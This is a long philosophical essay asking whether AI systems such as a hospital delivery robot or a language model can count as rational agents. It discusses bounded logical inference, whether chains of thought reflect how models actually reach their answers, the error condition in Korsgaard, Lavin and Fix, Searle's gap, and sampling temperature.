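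The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed in *Minimal Rationality* (1981) that a rational agent must make some, but not all, of the inferences that are apt given its beliefs and desires. The nurse in the cold room should conclude that turning on the heater will warm her patient. She need not conclude that either the heater works or the moon is made of cheese, although that also follows from her beliefs. Cherniak's condition does not specify how many inferences are enough, but it rules out a creature that makes none, so a rational agent must use its logical ability at least some of the time.

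### Coming to know something by thinking

Duc's own solution requires only that the agent be able to think logically. He treats each inference as an action that takes the agent from one state of knowledge to another. In his logic, the agent will know a conclusion if she performs the right steps, but he doesn't assume that she knows it already.

Suppose the hospital robot knows three things:

- *p*: the lift is out of order.
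- If *p* then *q*: if the lift is out of order, the medicine must go by the ramp.
- If *q* then *r*: if the medicine goes by the ramp, it will take eight minutes.

In standard logic, the robot already knows *r*, but in Duc's logic it has to infer *r* using modus ponens, the rule that takes us from *A* and "if *A* then *B*" to *B*.

| Steps taken | What the robot has just worked out | What it used |
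|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | |
| 1 | *q* | *p*, and if *p* then *q* |
| 2 | *r* | *q*, and if *q* then *r* |

Duc sets no limit on the number of steps, but we can add one. If the robot has time for only one step, it can learn that the medicine must go by the ramp, but it needs a second step to learn how long the delivery will take.

The order of the steps also matters. In Duc's formal system, a step consists of applying modus ponens or recalling one of a few axioms. If the robot first tried to prove the general claim "if *p* then *r*" from those axioms, it would need five steps to prove it and a sixth to reach *r*. With a limit of two steps, it would run out of time, even though it could have reached *r* in two. So when time is short, being able to think logically includes being able to choose which steps to take.

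To keep his system simple, Duc then replaces the named steps with a single operator meaning "after some train of thought", which can be of any finite length. He proves that if *B* follows from *A* in ordinary propositional logic and the agent knows *A*, she can come to know *B* after some train of thought. None of the rules that produce omniscience hold in his system. An agent might even know no logical truths at a given moment and still be rational, because she could work them out.

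This removes omniscience from the agent's current knowledge, but the operator doesn't distinguish a conclusion two steps away from one 10³⁰ steps away. A robot with medicine to deliver needs a limit on its reasoning. *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (Solaki, Berto and Smets, 2019) offers a way to set one by assigning an amount of cognitive effort to each step of slow reasoning. Duc also assumes that the agent forgets nothing while thinking and that the facts stay the same. If a technician repairs the lift while the robot is reasoning, *p* is no longer true, and the robot may reach a conclusion that is already out of date.

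Duc's agent could have the ability to think logically all her life and never use it, like the laptop with the logic program that nobody opens. Adding Cherniak's condition solves this problem, as long as we apply it to her life as a whole. A sleeping person meets the condition because she makes many appropriate inferences when she is awake.

### An extra ability or a different kind of mind?

The philosopher Matthew Boyle would object to treating reason as something we can install. *Essentially Rational Animals* (Boyle, 2012) describes a tradition on which reason transforms all the main powers of the mind, rather than adding one more to those that other animals have. On this view, human perception and desire differ in kind from a dog's.

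In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012), Boyle criticises the view that we can understand perception and desire without reference to reason, and that reason is a separate power that monitors and regulates them. He thinks this view creates two problems like those Descartes faced after separating mind from body. The first is how reason could influence independent powers in the right way. The second is why a person should think of the animal whose perceptions and desires she oversees as "I" and not "it".

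If Boyle is right, we couldn't make the hospital robot rational by adding a logic module to its planner. The planner could send sentences to the module and get conclusions back, but the camera and motors would work as before. A trained network is harder to classify, because it uses much the same set of numbers for everything it does. But this overlap doesn't show that it perceives or wants anything in the light of reasons, as Boyle's view requires.

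Boyle's view has critics. A talk titled *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argues that if other animals don't perceive in exactly the sense that people do, they don't perceive at all. But it is hard to accept that a dog catching a ball doesn't perceive it. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, finds an "additive" element in Boyle's recent work, which treats the capacity for reflection as a further accomplishment. If reflection can come later, it is less clear how much of reason must be present throughout the mind from the start.

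A different approach considers abilities one at a time. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask when we should say that a model can do something. A single success or failure shows little. A program that prints words at random could produce a valid proof by luck, and someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may get it wrong in bad light. Cognitive scientists call what a person can do their *competence* and what they do on a given occasion their *performance*.

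We might therefore say that a model can do a task if it does it reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think this would count coincidences as abilities. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be correct, but the model hasn't added anything. They propose instead a conditional analysis, on which a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Trying here doesn't require a mind. It means, roughly, that the model is doing the task in question and not another one that happens to give the same answer.

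Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents, and their analysis would let a model have a logical ability without anything else that Boyle associates with reason. The analysis helps us find out whether a model has the ability, but whether the ability makes it a rational agent is a separate question. The laptop suggests that Boyle is at least partly right about this second question, because reason has to guide belief and action. But reason need not transform everything. For example, someone who has measured the two lines in a familiar visual illusion still sees one as longer, although she knows they are equal.

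### Hidden ability in language models

Researchers have evidence that some models can reason better than their answers show. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems may still fail on variations of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal weighs more than a kilogram of feathers. Sceptics conclude that the models have memorised common patterns and lack the underlying competence. But people's reasoning also depends on what an argument is about. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models in 2024.

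Studying the inside of a network can help us tell these explanations apart. The argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false. Millière and Buckner describe work by Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can form a circuit, a part of the network that does a particular job, for solving such arguments whatever their subject. Stored knowledge elsewhere in the network can override this circuit, particularly when logic and belief conflict. A model that rejected the penguin argument for this reason would be like the vase expert in bad light. It would also fall short of its own competence while doing exactly what its network determines, which is hard to describe in the terms of the error argument.

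In another 2025 study that Millière and Buckner discuss, Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to trace values through short programs. Given *a* = 5, *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*, for example, such a model has to work out that *c* is 5, by a chain much like the robot's. The network relied on shallow shortcuts early in training but later developed a general method that worked for any variables and values. Because it learned only this artificial task, the study shows that transformers can acquire such an ability, but not how far ordinary language models have done so.

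A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so we need to decide how often it must succeed to count as able to do a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a task. If the probability is practically zero, the task is beyond the model, and if it is above a chosen threshold, the model has a stable ability. This definition matters to the debate over whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, creates new reasoning abilities or brings out old ones.

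Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all 20 right in about 12% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will get all 20 right in about 82% of attempts. The training would have made the model more reliable without teaching it any new steps. Whether the model already had the ability before training depends on whether we judge ability by the individual steps or by the whole solution.

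A model's messages to its user may also be a poor guide to what it can do. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines transcripts from tests that have become too easy for their scores to distinguish between models. In some domains, the models' reasoning and tool use contained information about how capable they were, while their messages did not. This is evidence that a model's messages can hide its abilities, though not specifically its ability to think logically.

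### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Many recent models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and it often reads like a careful proof. It would be good evidence of logical thinking if the model reached its answer by following the steps it wrote. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several studies that cast doubt on whether models do this.

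In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a model's readable steps. In 2025, the laboratory of the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati replaced a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. A third group studied leading open models and found that 30% to 60% of their written steps had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. The remaining steps, a large share of the total, may have affected the answers.

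Writing something seems to help a model. Millière and Buckner note that a chain of thought lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that it can't solve in a single pass through its network. The extra text lets it do more computation, even if the words don't describe that computation. Kambhampati compares this to a person mumbling to jog their memory.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the sceptical view. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that an earlier critique by researchers at Apple depended on a quirk in models that are now obsolete. The sceptics who spoke to the magazine agreed that results from smaller open models may not apply to the newest ones. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. When an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem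 in mathematics in May 2026, the company released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning.

These studies support only Duc's vaguer claim that the agent reaches the conclusion after some train of thought, even though a chain of thought looks like a list of the named steps in his logic. That may be enough for the ability account, since people are often wrong about how they reached a conclusion, and we don't usually take this to mean that they can't reason. But the steps a model writes may not be how it reached its answer, so we can't establish its logical ability just by reading a good proof it has written. We would also have to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

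## Must a rational agent be able to go wrong?

People who can think logically often fail to, and any account of rational agency has to allow for that. The error argument relies on a stronger premise, called the error condition, that a being with no way of failing would not be a rational agent. Philosophers disagree about what this premise means and whether it is true.

### Traffic laws and gravity

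*The Error Condition* (Fix 2019) starts from the difference between norms and laws of nature. Someone who drives on the left along Route 66 breaks American traffic law without falsifying it, whereas a fruit that fell too fast would falsify a formulation of the law of gravity. On this view, it must be possible to break a norm. If no driver could leave the right-hand side of the road, "drivers keep to the right" would be a description of the traffic and not an instruction.

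The error condition says that a norm applies to an agent only if she can violate it. It is the counterpart of a better-known principle, "ought implies can", which says that a norm applies to an agent only if she can meet it. On that principle, it would be senseless to require a nurse to be on two wards at once. The error condition implies that it would be just as senseless to require her to be on fewer than two, since she could not do otherwise.

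But the contrast with gravity shows only that a norm would still hold if someone broke it. It doesn't follow that everyone subject to the norm can break it. Suppose a woman rides a mobility scooter that can't go faster than 13 km/h. She can't break a speed limit of 50 km/h, but it would be odd to say that the limit doesn't apply to her. If she somehow reached 60, she would be breaking it like anyone else.

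### Why Korsgaard thinks we must be able to disobey

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, claims in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that a rational agent must herself be able to disobey, resist or fail to follow any principle that binds her. Her main concern is the principle that we should take the means to our ends. Most philosophers accept this principle without asking where its authority comes from. Korsgaard thinks the empiricist tradition, which she associates with Hume, cannot explain how it could guide anyone.

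If we infer people's ends from whatever they do, nobody can violate the principle that we should take the means to our ends. A man may say he wants to get fit, know that this takes exercise, and stay in bed. But if staying in bed shows that his real end was rest, he has taken an effective means to it. A principle that nobody can violate can't help anyone decide what to do. Utility functions over whole histories have the same defect, since they make even a stone count as rational.

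The man must therefore be able to have an end and fail to pursue it. In the examples Fix quotes from Korsgaard, something interferes with a person's reason: depression leaves her inert, terror paralyses her, or she cannot face a painful means to her end.

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, applies the same thinking to Kant's two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative, such as "exercise if you want to be healthy", binds only those who have a certain end. The categorical imperative, which requires us to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws, binds every rational being whatever its ends. Korsgaard argues that conforming to both is constitutive of action, or part of what makes something an action. But she also insists that it must be possible to disobey them, which seems impossible if every action has to conform to them.

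### Badly built houses and defective actions

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard explains how actions can be defective by comparing them to houses. The function of a house is to provide habitable shelter, and a house is good or bad according to how well it does this. A builder who leaves gaps in the roof has still built a house, though a bad one, while a builder who leaves out the roof and the walls has only made a heap of materials. The function of action, in her view, is to make the agent the unified author of what she does. A bad action is defective because it does this poorly, but it is still an action to some degree.

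Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, doubts that treating action as a matter of degree solves the problem. A false belief is fully a belief and also completely wrong, but if badness makes something less of an action, nothing can be both fully an action and completely wrong. The worse someone acts, the less the standard for actions applies to what she does, and the less force criticism of her has.

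Pauer-Studer (2017) further objects, in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, that people who do evil often plan it carefully and may be as unified as anyone. A fraudster who keeps up a false identity for ten years, for example, shows self-control.

Pauer-Studer's alternative draws on games. If a chess player once moves a pawn the wrong way, her opponent corrects her and the game continues. If she keeps doing it, he will conclude that she has stopped playing chess. A player can therefore break a rule that helps define an activity and still be engaged in it, as long as she still accepts the rule. Pauer-Studer treats the categorical imperative as defining morality in this way, rather than agency as such, so her account allows for agents who act immorally.

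Chess also suggests that we should apply the error condition to one norm at a time. A chess program that generates only legal moves can't move a pawn the wrong way, but it can still lose its queen for nothing. Even if the program wasn't subject to the rules about pawns because it can't break them, it could still fall short of the standards of good play.

Silverstein considers the view that a thing's function depends partly on its designer's intentions. On this view, something whose function is to provide shelter can fail to provide any. The hospital robot would fit easily, because its function would be to deliver medicine even if it never delivered any. But this kind of failure only makes the robot defective, like a leaking house. It doesn't make the robot irrational, because a thing must also be an agent to be irrational.

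### Three readings and the hospital robot

Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes three things the error condition might mean. As Fix presents them, a norm applies to an agent only if:

- **Logical reading:** some possible agent could violate the norm, whether or not this one could.
- **Weak reading:** this agent could violate the norm, for whatever reason. A mistake about the facts that leads it to do the wrong thing would be enough.
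- **Strong reading:** this agent could violate the norm through a purely practical error, which does not come from faulty thinking about the facts.

The strong reading implies the weak one, which implies the logical one. To see how they differ, suppose the robot has to take medicine to a ward, the lift is out of order, and the norm is to take a sufficient means to one's end.

On the logical reading, the norm meets the condition, because waiting at a broken lift all night would violate it and the tired colleague who opened the window could do that. It doesn't matter what the robot itself can do, so the error argument fails. Meeting the condition does not show that the norm applies to the robot, because the condition is only one requirement among others, and the thermostat would meet it too.

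On the weak reading, the robot itself must be able to go wrong. Suppose the robot's camera takes a clear picture of a notice on the lift, but its network classifies the notice as an advertisement, so the robot goes to the lift and waits. It has failed to take a sufficient means because it misjudged evidence it had. (If the notice had fallen off, the robot would be more like Lois, who had no way of knowing about the salmonella in her fish.) The robot therefore meets this requirement, provided the misjudgement counts as its own error and not its engineers'. The network has broken none of its own rules, so the error argument depends on its fourth step, the claim that only a breach of those rules could be the system's own error.

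The strong reading requires more of the robot, which would have to register that the lift isn't working and that the ramp leads to the ward, and then go to the lift anyway, with none of its parts broken. The hand-written planner can't do this, because it always sends the motors the route with the highest figure. If the strong reading is right, the planner is arational, and the norm does not apply to it. A robot that runs on a language model is harder to classify, since it might write that it should take the ramp and then call the lift. But written reasoning doesn't always produce a model's behaviour, so this alone would not show that the robot had acted against its own conclusion.

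Suppose the language-model robot sometimes acts against its own conclusions, and engineers find a way to prevent this. On the strong reading, the norm would then no longer apply to the robot, because it always does what it has concluded it should do. A defender of this reading could accept that result, but most people would expect a more reliable connection between judgement and action to make a system more rational.

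### Is there a power to disobey?

Lavin objects to readings that require the agent herself to be able to err. In his view, the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow certain principles, and this is why every agent is committed to following them. If it were equally a capacity to violate them, it could no longer explain that commitment. He compares a power to resist reason to a power not to see. Blindness can affect creatures that have sight, but it is not a further ability they have.

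Fix develops this into a dilemma. Suppose that following a principle and violating it are two activities on the same level. If an agent has a separate capacity for each, she needs an answer about which to use. But she could follow or violate any answer, so it amounts to "take the ramp or don't". Nobody can violate that instruction, so under the error condition it isn't a norm. If she has a single capacity to do both, her instruction is "take the ramp and don't", which nobody can follow. Either way, norms for action are impossible.

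Lavin thinks the logical reading escapes his objection. Fix disagrees, because a merely possible agent who violated the norm would also have to treat violation as an activity. Fix thinks the trouble comes from thinking of error as something anyone *does*.

If Lavin and Fix are right, people lack the power to defy their own rules, just as programs do. This undermines one intuitive contrast between the two. People are liable to error, but machines may be too.

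### Kant's perfectly good will

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a being that is rational and cannot err. People experience the principles of reason as commands, he says, because their inclinations can conflict with them. A perfectly good will, such as God's, would have no such inclinations and would by its nature do what reason requires. Kant concludes that it makes no sense to tell such a will what it ought to do.

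A perfectly good will is a problem for the error argument whether or not norms of reason apply to it. If they do, then a norm can apply to a being that cannot break it, so the weak and strong readings are false. If they do not, because a norm must be able to constrain whatever it applies to, then a rational agent need not be subject to norms of reason, so the argument's first step is false.

A defender of the argument must therefore deny that a perfectly good will is a rational agent. One way is to follow Korsgaard, who holds that we can think of even a perfectly rational will as guided by reason only if we also think of it as able to resist reason. But this repeats the disputed claim, which Kant's example is supposed to make us doubt. Fix sets aside beings that know and control everything that could affect their success, because he thinks they would have no undeveloped potential and so tell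 us little about agents like us.

Kant's perfectly good will can't go wrong because it wills only what is good, whereas the hospital robot follows its program however bad the program is. Kant's example therefore gives no reason to call the robot rational, but it does suggest that being unable to err would not be enough to disqualify it.

Lavin imagines a person who has trained herself so well that she always acts correctly, and not by luck. Lavin argues that if she would go wrong in some situation, it would be luck that she was not in it, and so her success would be luck too. A perfectly rational person must therefore be in no danger of error, though the principles of reason still apply to her.

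Bradford Cokelet's *Ideal Agency and the Possibility of Error* (2008) was the only reply to Lavin that Fix knew of. Fix's own response is that even a perfect person can fail because of the world around her. He imagines an expert who builds a sandcastle further from the sea than the water has ever reached. An undiscovered underwater volcano erupts and sends in a wave that destroys it. She has failed, but not through lack of skill. Her skill still explains her successes, although they also depend on the sea staying where it is.

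### Walking, tripping and exploding

Fix's account of error depends on a distinction between capacities and vulnerabilities. A *capacity* is a potential for activity, such as the ability to walk. A *vulnerability* is a potential to undergo something without any activity of one's own, such as exploding. Fix tells them apart by asking whether we can exercise or develop the potential well or badly, as we can with walking but not with exploding. The capacity a person is using also determines the standard for using it. Someone who is given 36 and 18 and answers 54 is right if she is adding and wrong if she is dividing.

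Anyone who can walk can also trip, and a goldfish can do neither. But tripping is something that can happen to a person when she walks, not a second skill. Fix finds the same thought in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who called the ability to spell a competence and the possibility of misspelling a liability.

Fix therefore keeps the strong reading but changes what it requires. A principle is a norm for my action only if a basic error against it can *happen* in my action. An error is basic if it does not come from a mistake in using some other capacity, such as reasoning about facts. Many such errors are ordinary. Fix borrows an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin in which a man hears the order "right turn", pays attention, knows his right from his left, and still turns left.

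This version of the strong reading is easier for a machine to satisfy. Suppose the robot's planner selects the ramp, but its steering takes it towards the lift. A defender of the error argument would call this a malfunction, something that merely happened to the robot. But on Fix's account, human errors are also things that happen, so the defender needs another way to distinguish a machine's malfunctions from a person's mistakes.

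Fix also counts failures with entirely external causes, like the loss of the sandcastle, as errors. The robot could then err whenever a normally reliable lift jammed. This seems too broad for norms of reason. The pedestrian who died in a freak accident failed to cross the street, but he did not reason badly. If we exclude external failures, however, Fix's perfectly rational person can no longer err, and Lavin's objection applies again.

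Deliberate wrongdoing creates a different problem, because the fraudster with the false identity doesn't seem to have gone wrong by accident. Fix leaves intentional violations aside in *The Error Condition*, but his *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities* (2026) considers related cases that seem to refute the claim that people always act for the sake of something they take to be good. He argues that these cases are possible but odd exercises of the capacity to act.

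### Do only organisms have capacities?

If outside failures count as errors, the robot can clearly err. Fix excludes the robot for a different reason. He claims that only organisms can be active and have capacities, and that everything else has only vulnerabilities. If he is right, the robot's trips to the ward are not its own activities, so no norm applies to them by nature.

Fix assumes this claim without arguing for it. His example of something inorganic is a rock, which is never active, and he does not discuss machines. A rock is an easy case, and we can learn little from it about a robot that steers around trolleys. His test doesn't help either, because he presents it as a way of sorting the potentials of an organism. If we apply it more widely, the robot seems to pass, since it can deliver medicine well or badly and its network can improve with practice.

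His explanation of human error doesn't seem to depend on our being alive. He argues that even a perfectly rational person can fail, because she is finite and acts in a world that she only partly knows and controls. He says people are finite because they are organisms, but robots are finite too.

A defender of the claim could say that an organism's standards are its own, while a machine's come from its makers or users. A plant's roots take up water well or badly because of what the plant needs to live. The robot delivers medicine well or badly because of what the hospital wants, and different standards would apply if the hospital used it for something else. This difference is real but may not be decisive. Children get many of their standards from other people, and those standards still become their own. Korsgaard's account also gives a house a standard that depends on its internal organisation,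 even though a house is not alive.

Plants pose another difficulty for using Fix's claim against machines. He counts their nutrition as an activity, so they have capacities and can exercise them badly, yet nobody thinks a plant with shallow roots is irrational. Being alive is therefore not enough to make a thing subject to norms of *reason*. It might still be necessary, but showing that would require an argument about how reasoning is related to life.

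### Praise and blame

*Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a University of Michigan dissertation, bases the demand that moral agents be able to fail on what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes. These are responses, such as resentment and gratitude, to the good or ill will that people show towards us. The dissertation rejects two other justifications for the demand, one based on Wittgenstein's ideas about what it takes to follow a rule and the other on the moral importance of having been able to do otherwise.

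Suppose a nurse waits an hour for urgent medicine because the colleague bringing it stopped to chat. She resents him, but would stop if she learned that he had been delayed by a seizure instead. If a robot brings the medicine late, she may swear at it, but she will probably report a fault. If the requirement that a rational agent be able to go wrong comes from reactive attitudes such as resentment, the important question is whether it could ever make sense to resent the robot. The robot's being able to break its own rules might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

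The dissertation is mainly about ethics, but it suggests that a similar principle could justify the demand for fallibility in practical reason and the theory of knowledge. That extension is less convincing if it relies on the same attitudes, because people often criticise reasoning without resenting anyone. A teacher can mark a proof as invalid without blaming the pupil, and a commentator can call a chess program's move a blunder. The commentator may be speaking loosely, but the teacher isn't, so a being could be subject to norms of reason even when nobody has grounds to blame it.

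## Does rational choice require a real option of choosing irrationally?

A robot could make mistakes without ever facing a choice. If its network misreads the notice on the lift, the robot errs by waiting there, but it was never free to take the ramp instead. The philosopher John Searle thought that rational agents need this kind of freedom. The error condition requires only that an agent might go wrong, but Searle also required that an irrational option really be open to her when she decides.

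### Searle's gap

In *Rationality in action*, Searle (2001) uses the name "classical model of rationality" for the view that a rational person's beliefs and desires cause her actions. He thinks this view describes addicts better than rational people. An addict's craving, together with his belief that the drug is in the drawer, may be enough to make him take it. Most people choosing a meal or a candidate feel that their reasons don't force their choice, and Searle calls this *the gap*.

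In his lecture *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, Searle (2010) finds the gap in three places. Our reasons don't seem to force our decision, our decision doesn't seem to force us to start acting, and starting doesn't seem to force us to finish, as when someone begins learning French and gives up. He also argues that we can't avoid relying on the gap when we choose, though we don't have to assume that we are free in order to digest food. A diner who believes that everything is determined can't tell the waiter that she will just wait and see what she orders, because waiting is also a choice, and she can understand it as her own action only by assuming that she is free.

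The argument of the book then runs roughly as follows:

1. To decide, a person must presuppose that her beliefs and desires haven't already settled what she will do.
2. Rationality can make a difference to what she does only if they really haven't settled it.
3. If they haven't, irrational options are open to her as well as rational ones.
4. So she can choose rationally only where she could also choose irrationally.

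Searle's lecture is about people and never mentions programs, but we can extend its argument to the hospital robot. The planner's rules and stored figures determine which route it takes. When the lift scores 95 and the ramp scores 90, the planner can't take the ramp unless something breaks. If the fourth step applies to every agent, the planner doesn't choose rationally even when it picks the best route. Searle would have a second reason to exclude the robot, since he holds that only a conscious agent can have free will.

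### Does a settled outcome leave reason nothing to do?

The restaurant example shows that nobody can make a decision just by predicting it. But this is also true of the planner, which can't find the better route by waiting to see which one it takes. It has to calculate both scores, and to do that it must treat both routes as options, even though its figures already determine which will score higher. Deliberation therefore requires options that the agent hasn't yet ruled out, and a deterministic system can have those.

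The second step is doubtful for a similar reason. The planner's calculation makes a difference in the ordinary sense that the robot would behave differently without it. When the designers score a jam at −200, the calculation sends the robot up the ramp. The blog post *Searle's Rationality in Action* (2014) quotes Searle's evolutionary argument for the opposite view. He argues that if the brain were deterministic, our elaborate conscious decision-making would make no difference to our survival, despite the biological resources it uses. The planner also uses resources, namely time and battery power, and its benefits justify their use even though every step is determined. Searle could reply that he is talking about *conscious* decision-making. The problem is then to explain what consciousness contributes, and it would remain even if the brain were not deterministic.

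The comparison with addiction also fails to show that determined choices are irrational. An addict's choice to take a drug and a diner's choice of a meal may both have sufficient causes, but only the diner's depends on how good her reasons are. The addict would take the drug even if he had excellent reasons not to, whereas a diner whose reasons determine her order would change it if the waiter told her that the fish had gone off.

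Reviewing Searle's *Rationality in Action*, Tuomela (2002) argues that motives can be a sufficient cause of a rational action. Suppose a man intends to open a window to air a room and, with no weakness of will to stop him, opens it. Tuomela thinks the man's motives, including his intention, were enough to produce the action, although he was still monitoring what he did and things could have gone wrong. Tuomela also objects to Searle's definition of a reason, which requires the agent not to see her reasons as sufficient causes, because young children act for reasons without having any such idea.

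### What if the brain is deterministic?

Searle admits that the gap may be an illusion. In *Neuroscience, Intentionality and Free Will* (2007), he points out that a scientist could presuppose her own free will throughout an investigation and still conclude that nobody has any. In the 2010 lecture he says that, from what we now know, determinism seems overwhelmingly likely to be true of human action. *Freedom and Neurobiology*, Mele's review of a later book by Searle, contrasts two opinions in the dispute over whether the brain is deterministic. David Hodgson holds that quantum effects quickly cancel out in anything as hot, wet and massive as a neuron, so the brain is deterministic for all practical purposes. The neurobiologist Benjamin Libet insists that nobody knows this.

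If rationality requires a real gap, proof that the brain is deterministic would show that nobody has ever acted rationally. In another review, *Rationality in Action*, Douglass thinks that this can't be right. A nurse who warmed a cold room by turning on the heater would then be no more rational than her colleague who opened the window. It seems more reasonable to reject Searle's second step than to make the nurse's rationality depend on what neuroscientists discover. The argument against programs therefore proves too much, because it would also count against people if their brains turned out to work like the planner in this respect.

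Searle could avoid this result by requiring only the *experience* of a gap. Humans would then still count as rational, but a program could no longer fail merely because its outcomes are determined, and we would have to ask whether it has the experience. Douglass doubts that even people have it. He argues that we never feel that causes are sufficient to produce a decision, so it is hard to see how we could feel that they are insufficient. Perhaps we feel only that we now have to decide, or are nervous about it. Searle would presumably answer that we do sometimes feel that causes are sufficient, because people with compulsions describe this feeling. But such people report that an urge is hard to resist, which is different from perceiving that it has a sufficient cause.

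Many philosophers are *compatibilists*, who think an action can be both free and determined if it comes from the person's own reasoning and not from threats or compulsion. Searle replies that this changes the subject, because he wants to know whether anything else could have happened. Mele observes that Searle excludes compatibilism by definition. The definition may suit a debate about free will, but it can't show that rational choice requires that kind of freedom.

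### Healing, harming and heating

Aristotle offers another way to understand what it takes to have a real alternative. In Book Theta of the *Metaphysics*, he distinguishes powers that involve reason from powers that don't. Fire can only heat, but a doctor can heal or harm, because anyone who knows what health is also knows what it is to lack it, and can use that knowledge for either purpose. Later philosophers call the doctor's ability a *two-way power*.

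A two-way power requires more than the ability to produce either of two outputs. A thermostat can turn the heating on or off, but each temperature produces only one result, and it has no knowledge that could serve opposite purposes. The hospital's planner comes closer. If an engineer reversed the sign of every utility, the planner would use the same map and probability of a jam to find the worse route. On an ordinary day, the reversed planner would compare −95 for the lift with −90 for the ramp and take the ramp. The same information can therefore help or hinder the patient.

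Something must still determine which way the robot uses that information. Aristotle saw that a doctor can't heal and harm the same patient at once, so the doctor's knowledge alone can't explain which he does. He concluded that desire or choice must determine it. In the planner, the utilities determine it, and the designers chose them. One could object that the robot has only half of a two-way power because it has no desires of its own. That objection is about where the robot's goals come from, and it would still apply even if the robot's choices were undetermined.

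Aristotle's account supports Searle less than it may seem to. He says that a doctor who wants to heal must act once a suitable patient is there and nothing prevents it, so desire closes Searle's gap between reasons and action. A two-way power also doesn't have to include the power to be irrational. A poisoner who uses her medical training efficiently is wicked, but she may reason perfectly well about how to reach her end.

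### Is the ability to act against reason worth having?

The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks we have no reason to want the freedom that Searle describes. In *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) and her book *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she argues that responsible agents need the ability to act in accordance with reason, and that an ability to act against it would add nothing worth having. Lavin, by contrast, doubted that an ability to act against reason exists at all.

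Wolf imagines two equally good swimmers on different beaches. Each sees a child in trouble, thinks the child needs help, and swims out to save it. One could have stayed on the beach, but the other understands the situation so well and is so committed to helping that she could not have. Wolf sees no reason to give the second swimmer less credit. That swimmer would stay on the beach if she saw that a lifeguard had already reached the child, so her inability to ignore the child is unlike an addict's inability to leave a drug alone.

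On Wolf's asymmetrical view, someone who does the right thing for the right reasons deserves credit even if she could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong deserves blame only if he could have done right. A man whose terrible childhood left him unable to see why cruelty is wrong would lack the ability that blame requires.

Wolf writes about moral responsibility in people. Applied to a deterministic machine, her view wouldn't disqualify the hospital robot for always taking the route it judges best, but it would require more than the present planner can do. If the designers forget to give urgent deliveries a higher score, the planner can't recognise that a dying patient matters more than lunch arriving on time. It acts well when the scores are good, but it can't tell whether they are. A machine that could recognise and act on the reasons behind the scores would meet Wolf's requirement,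 even if it couldn't act otherwise.

The robot's mistakes are harder to assess. Suppose its network reads almost every notice correctly but misreads this one. In a strict sense, it could not have produced a different answer given the same picture and network. Yet it has a general ability to read such notices, just as a person who gets a sum wrong can still add. If only the strict sense of "could" counts and the brain is deterministic, then people could never have avoided their mistakes either, and we would have to excuse everyone for everything. If the general ability is enough for people, determinism is no reason to demand more of the robot.

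A defender of Searle might say that being able to act against one's calculations is useful because the calculations may be wrong. A nurse may calculate that a dose is safe and still hesitate because it looks too large. But if her hesitation reflects her experience of normal doses, she is responding to a further reason. Wolf can accept this, since she claims only that the nurse doesn't also need the ability to give the large dose for no reason at all.

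### Does randomness open the gap?

So far, the planner has always taken the route with the higher score. The robot that runs on a language model can vary its route, because a random draw sends it to the lift with probability 0.9 and up the ramp with probability 0.1. Suppose the lift is clearly better. Over ten identical trips, the robot has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of taking the ramp at least once, so the worse option now seems to be open to it.

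Software usually produces its random numbers by applying a formula to a starting value, so the same starting value leads to the same route. Engineers could replace the formula with a physical source of randomness, but it wouldn't help. They can already adjust the odds with a setting called temperature. The model's odds of lift to ramp are 9 to 1, and a temperature of *T* changes them to 9^(1/*T*) to 1:

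| Temperature | Odds of lift to ramp | Probability of the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | about 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 25% |

If chance supplied the freedom that rational choice needs, engineers could give the robot more of it by raising the temperature, and the robot would take the worse route more often. It's hard to believe that this would bring the robot closer to being a rational agent. (Randomising can be rational when an opponent is trying to guess one's move, but then reasoning fixes the odds and the draw only carries them out.)

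Searle agrees that randomness isn't freedom. He suggests, though, that it may be a fallacy to assume that a system must be random because its parts are. Perhaps conscious decisions could get their indeterminism from the particles in the brain without being random themselves. He calls this extremely unlikely and jokes that it would replace one mystery with three. The idea wouldn't apply to the language model in any case, because the random draw itself selects the model's route.

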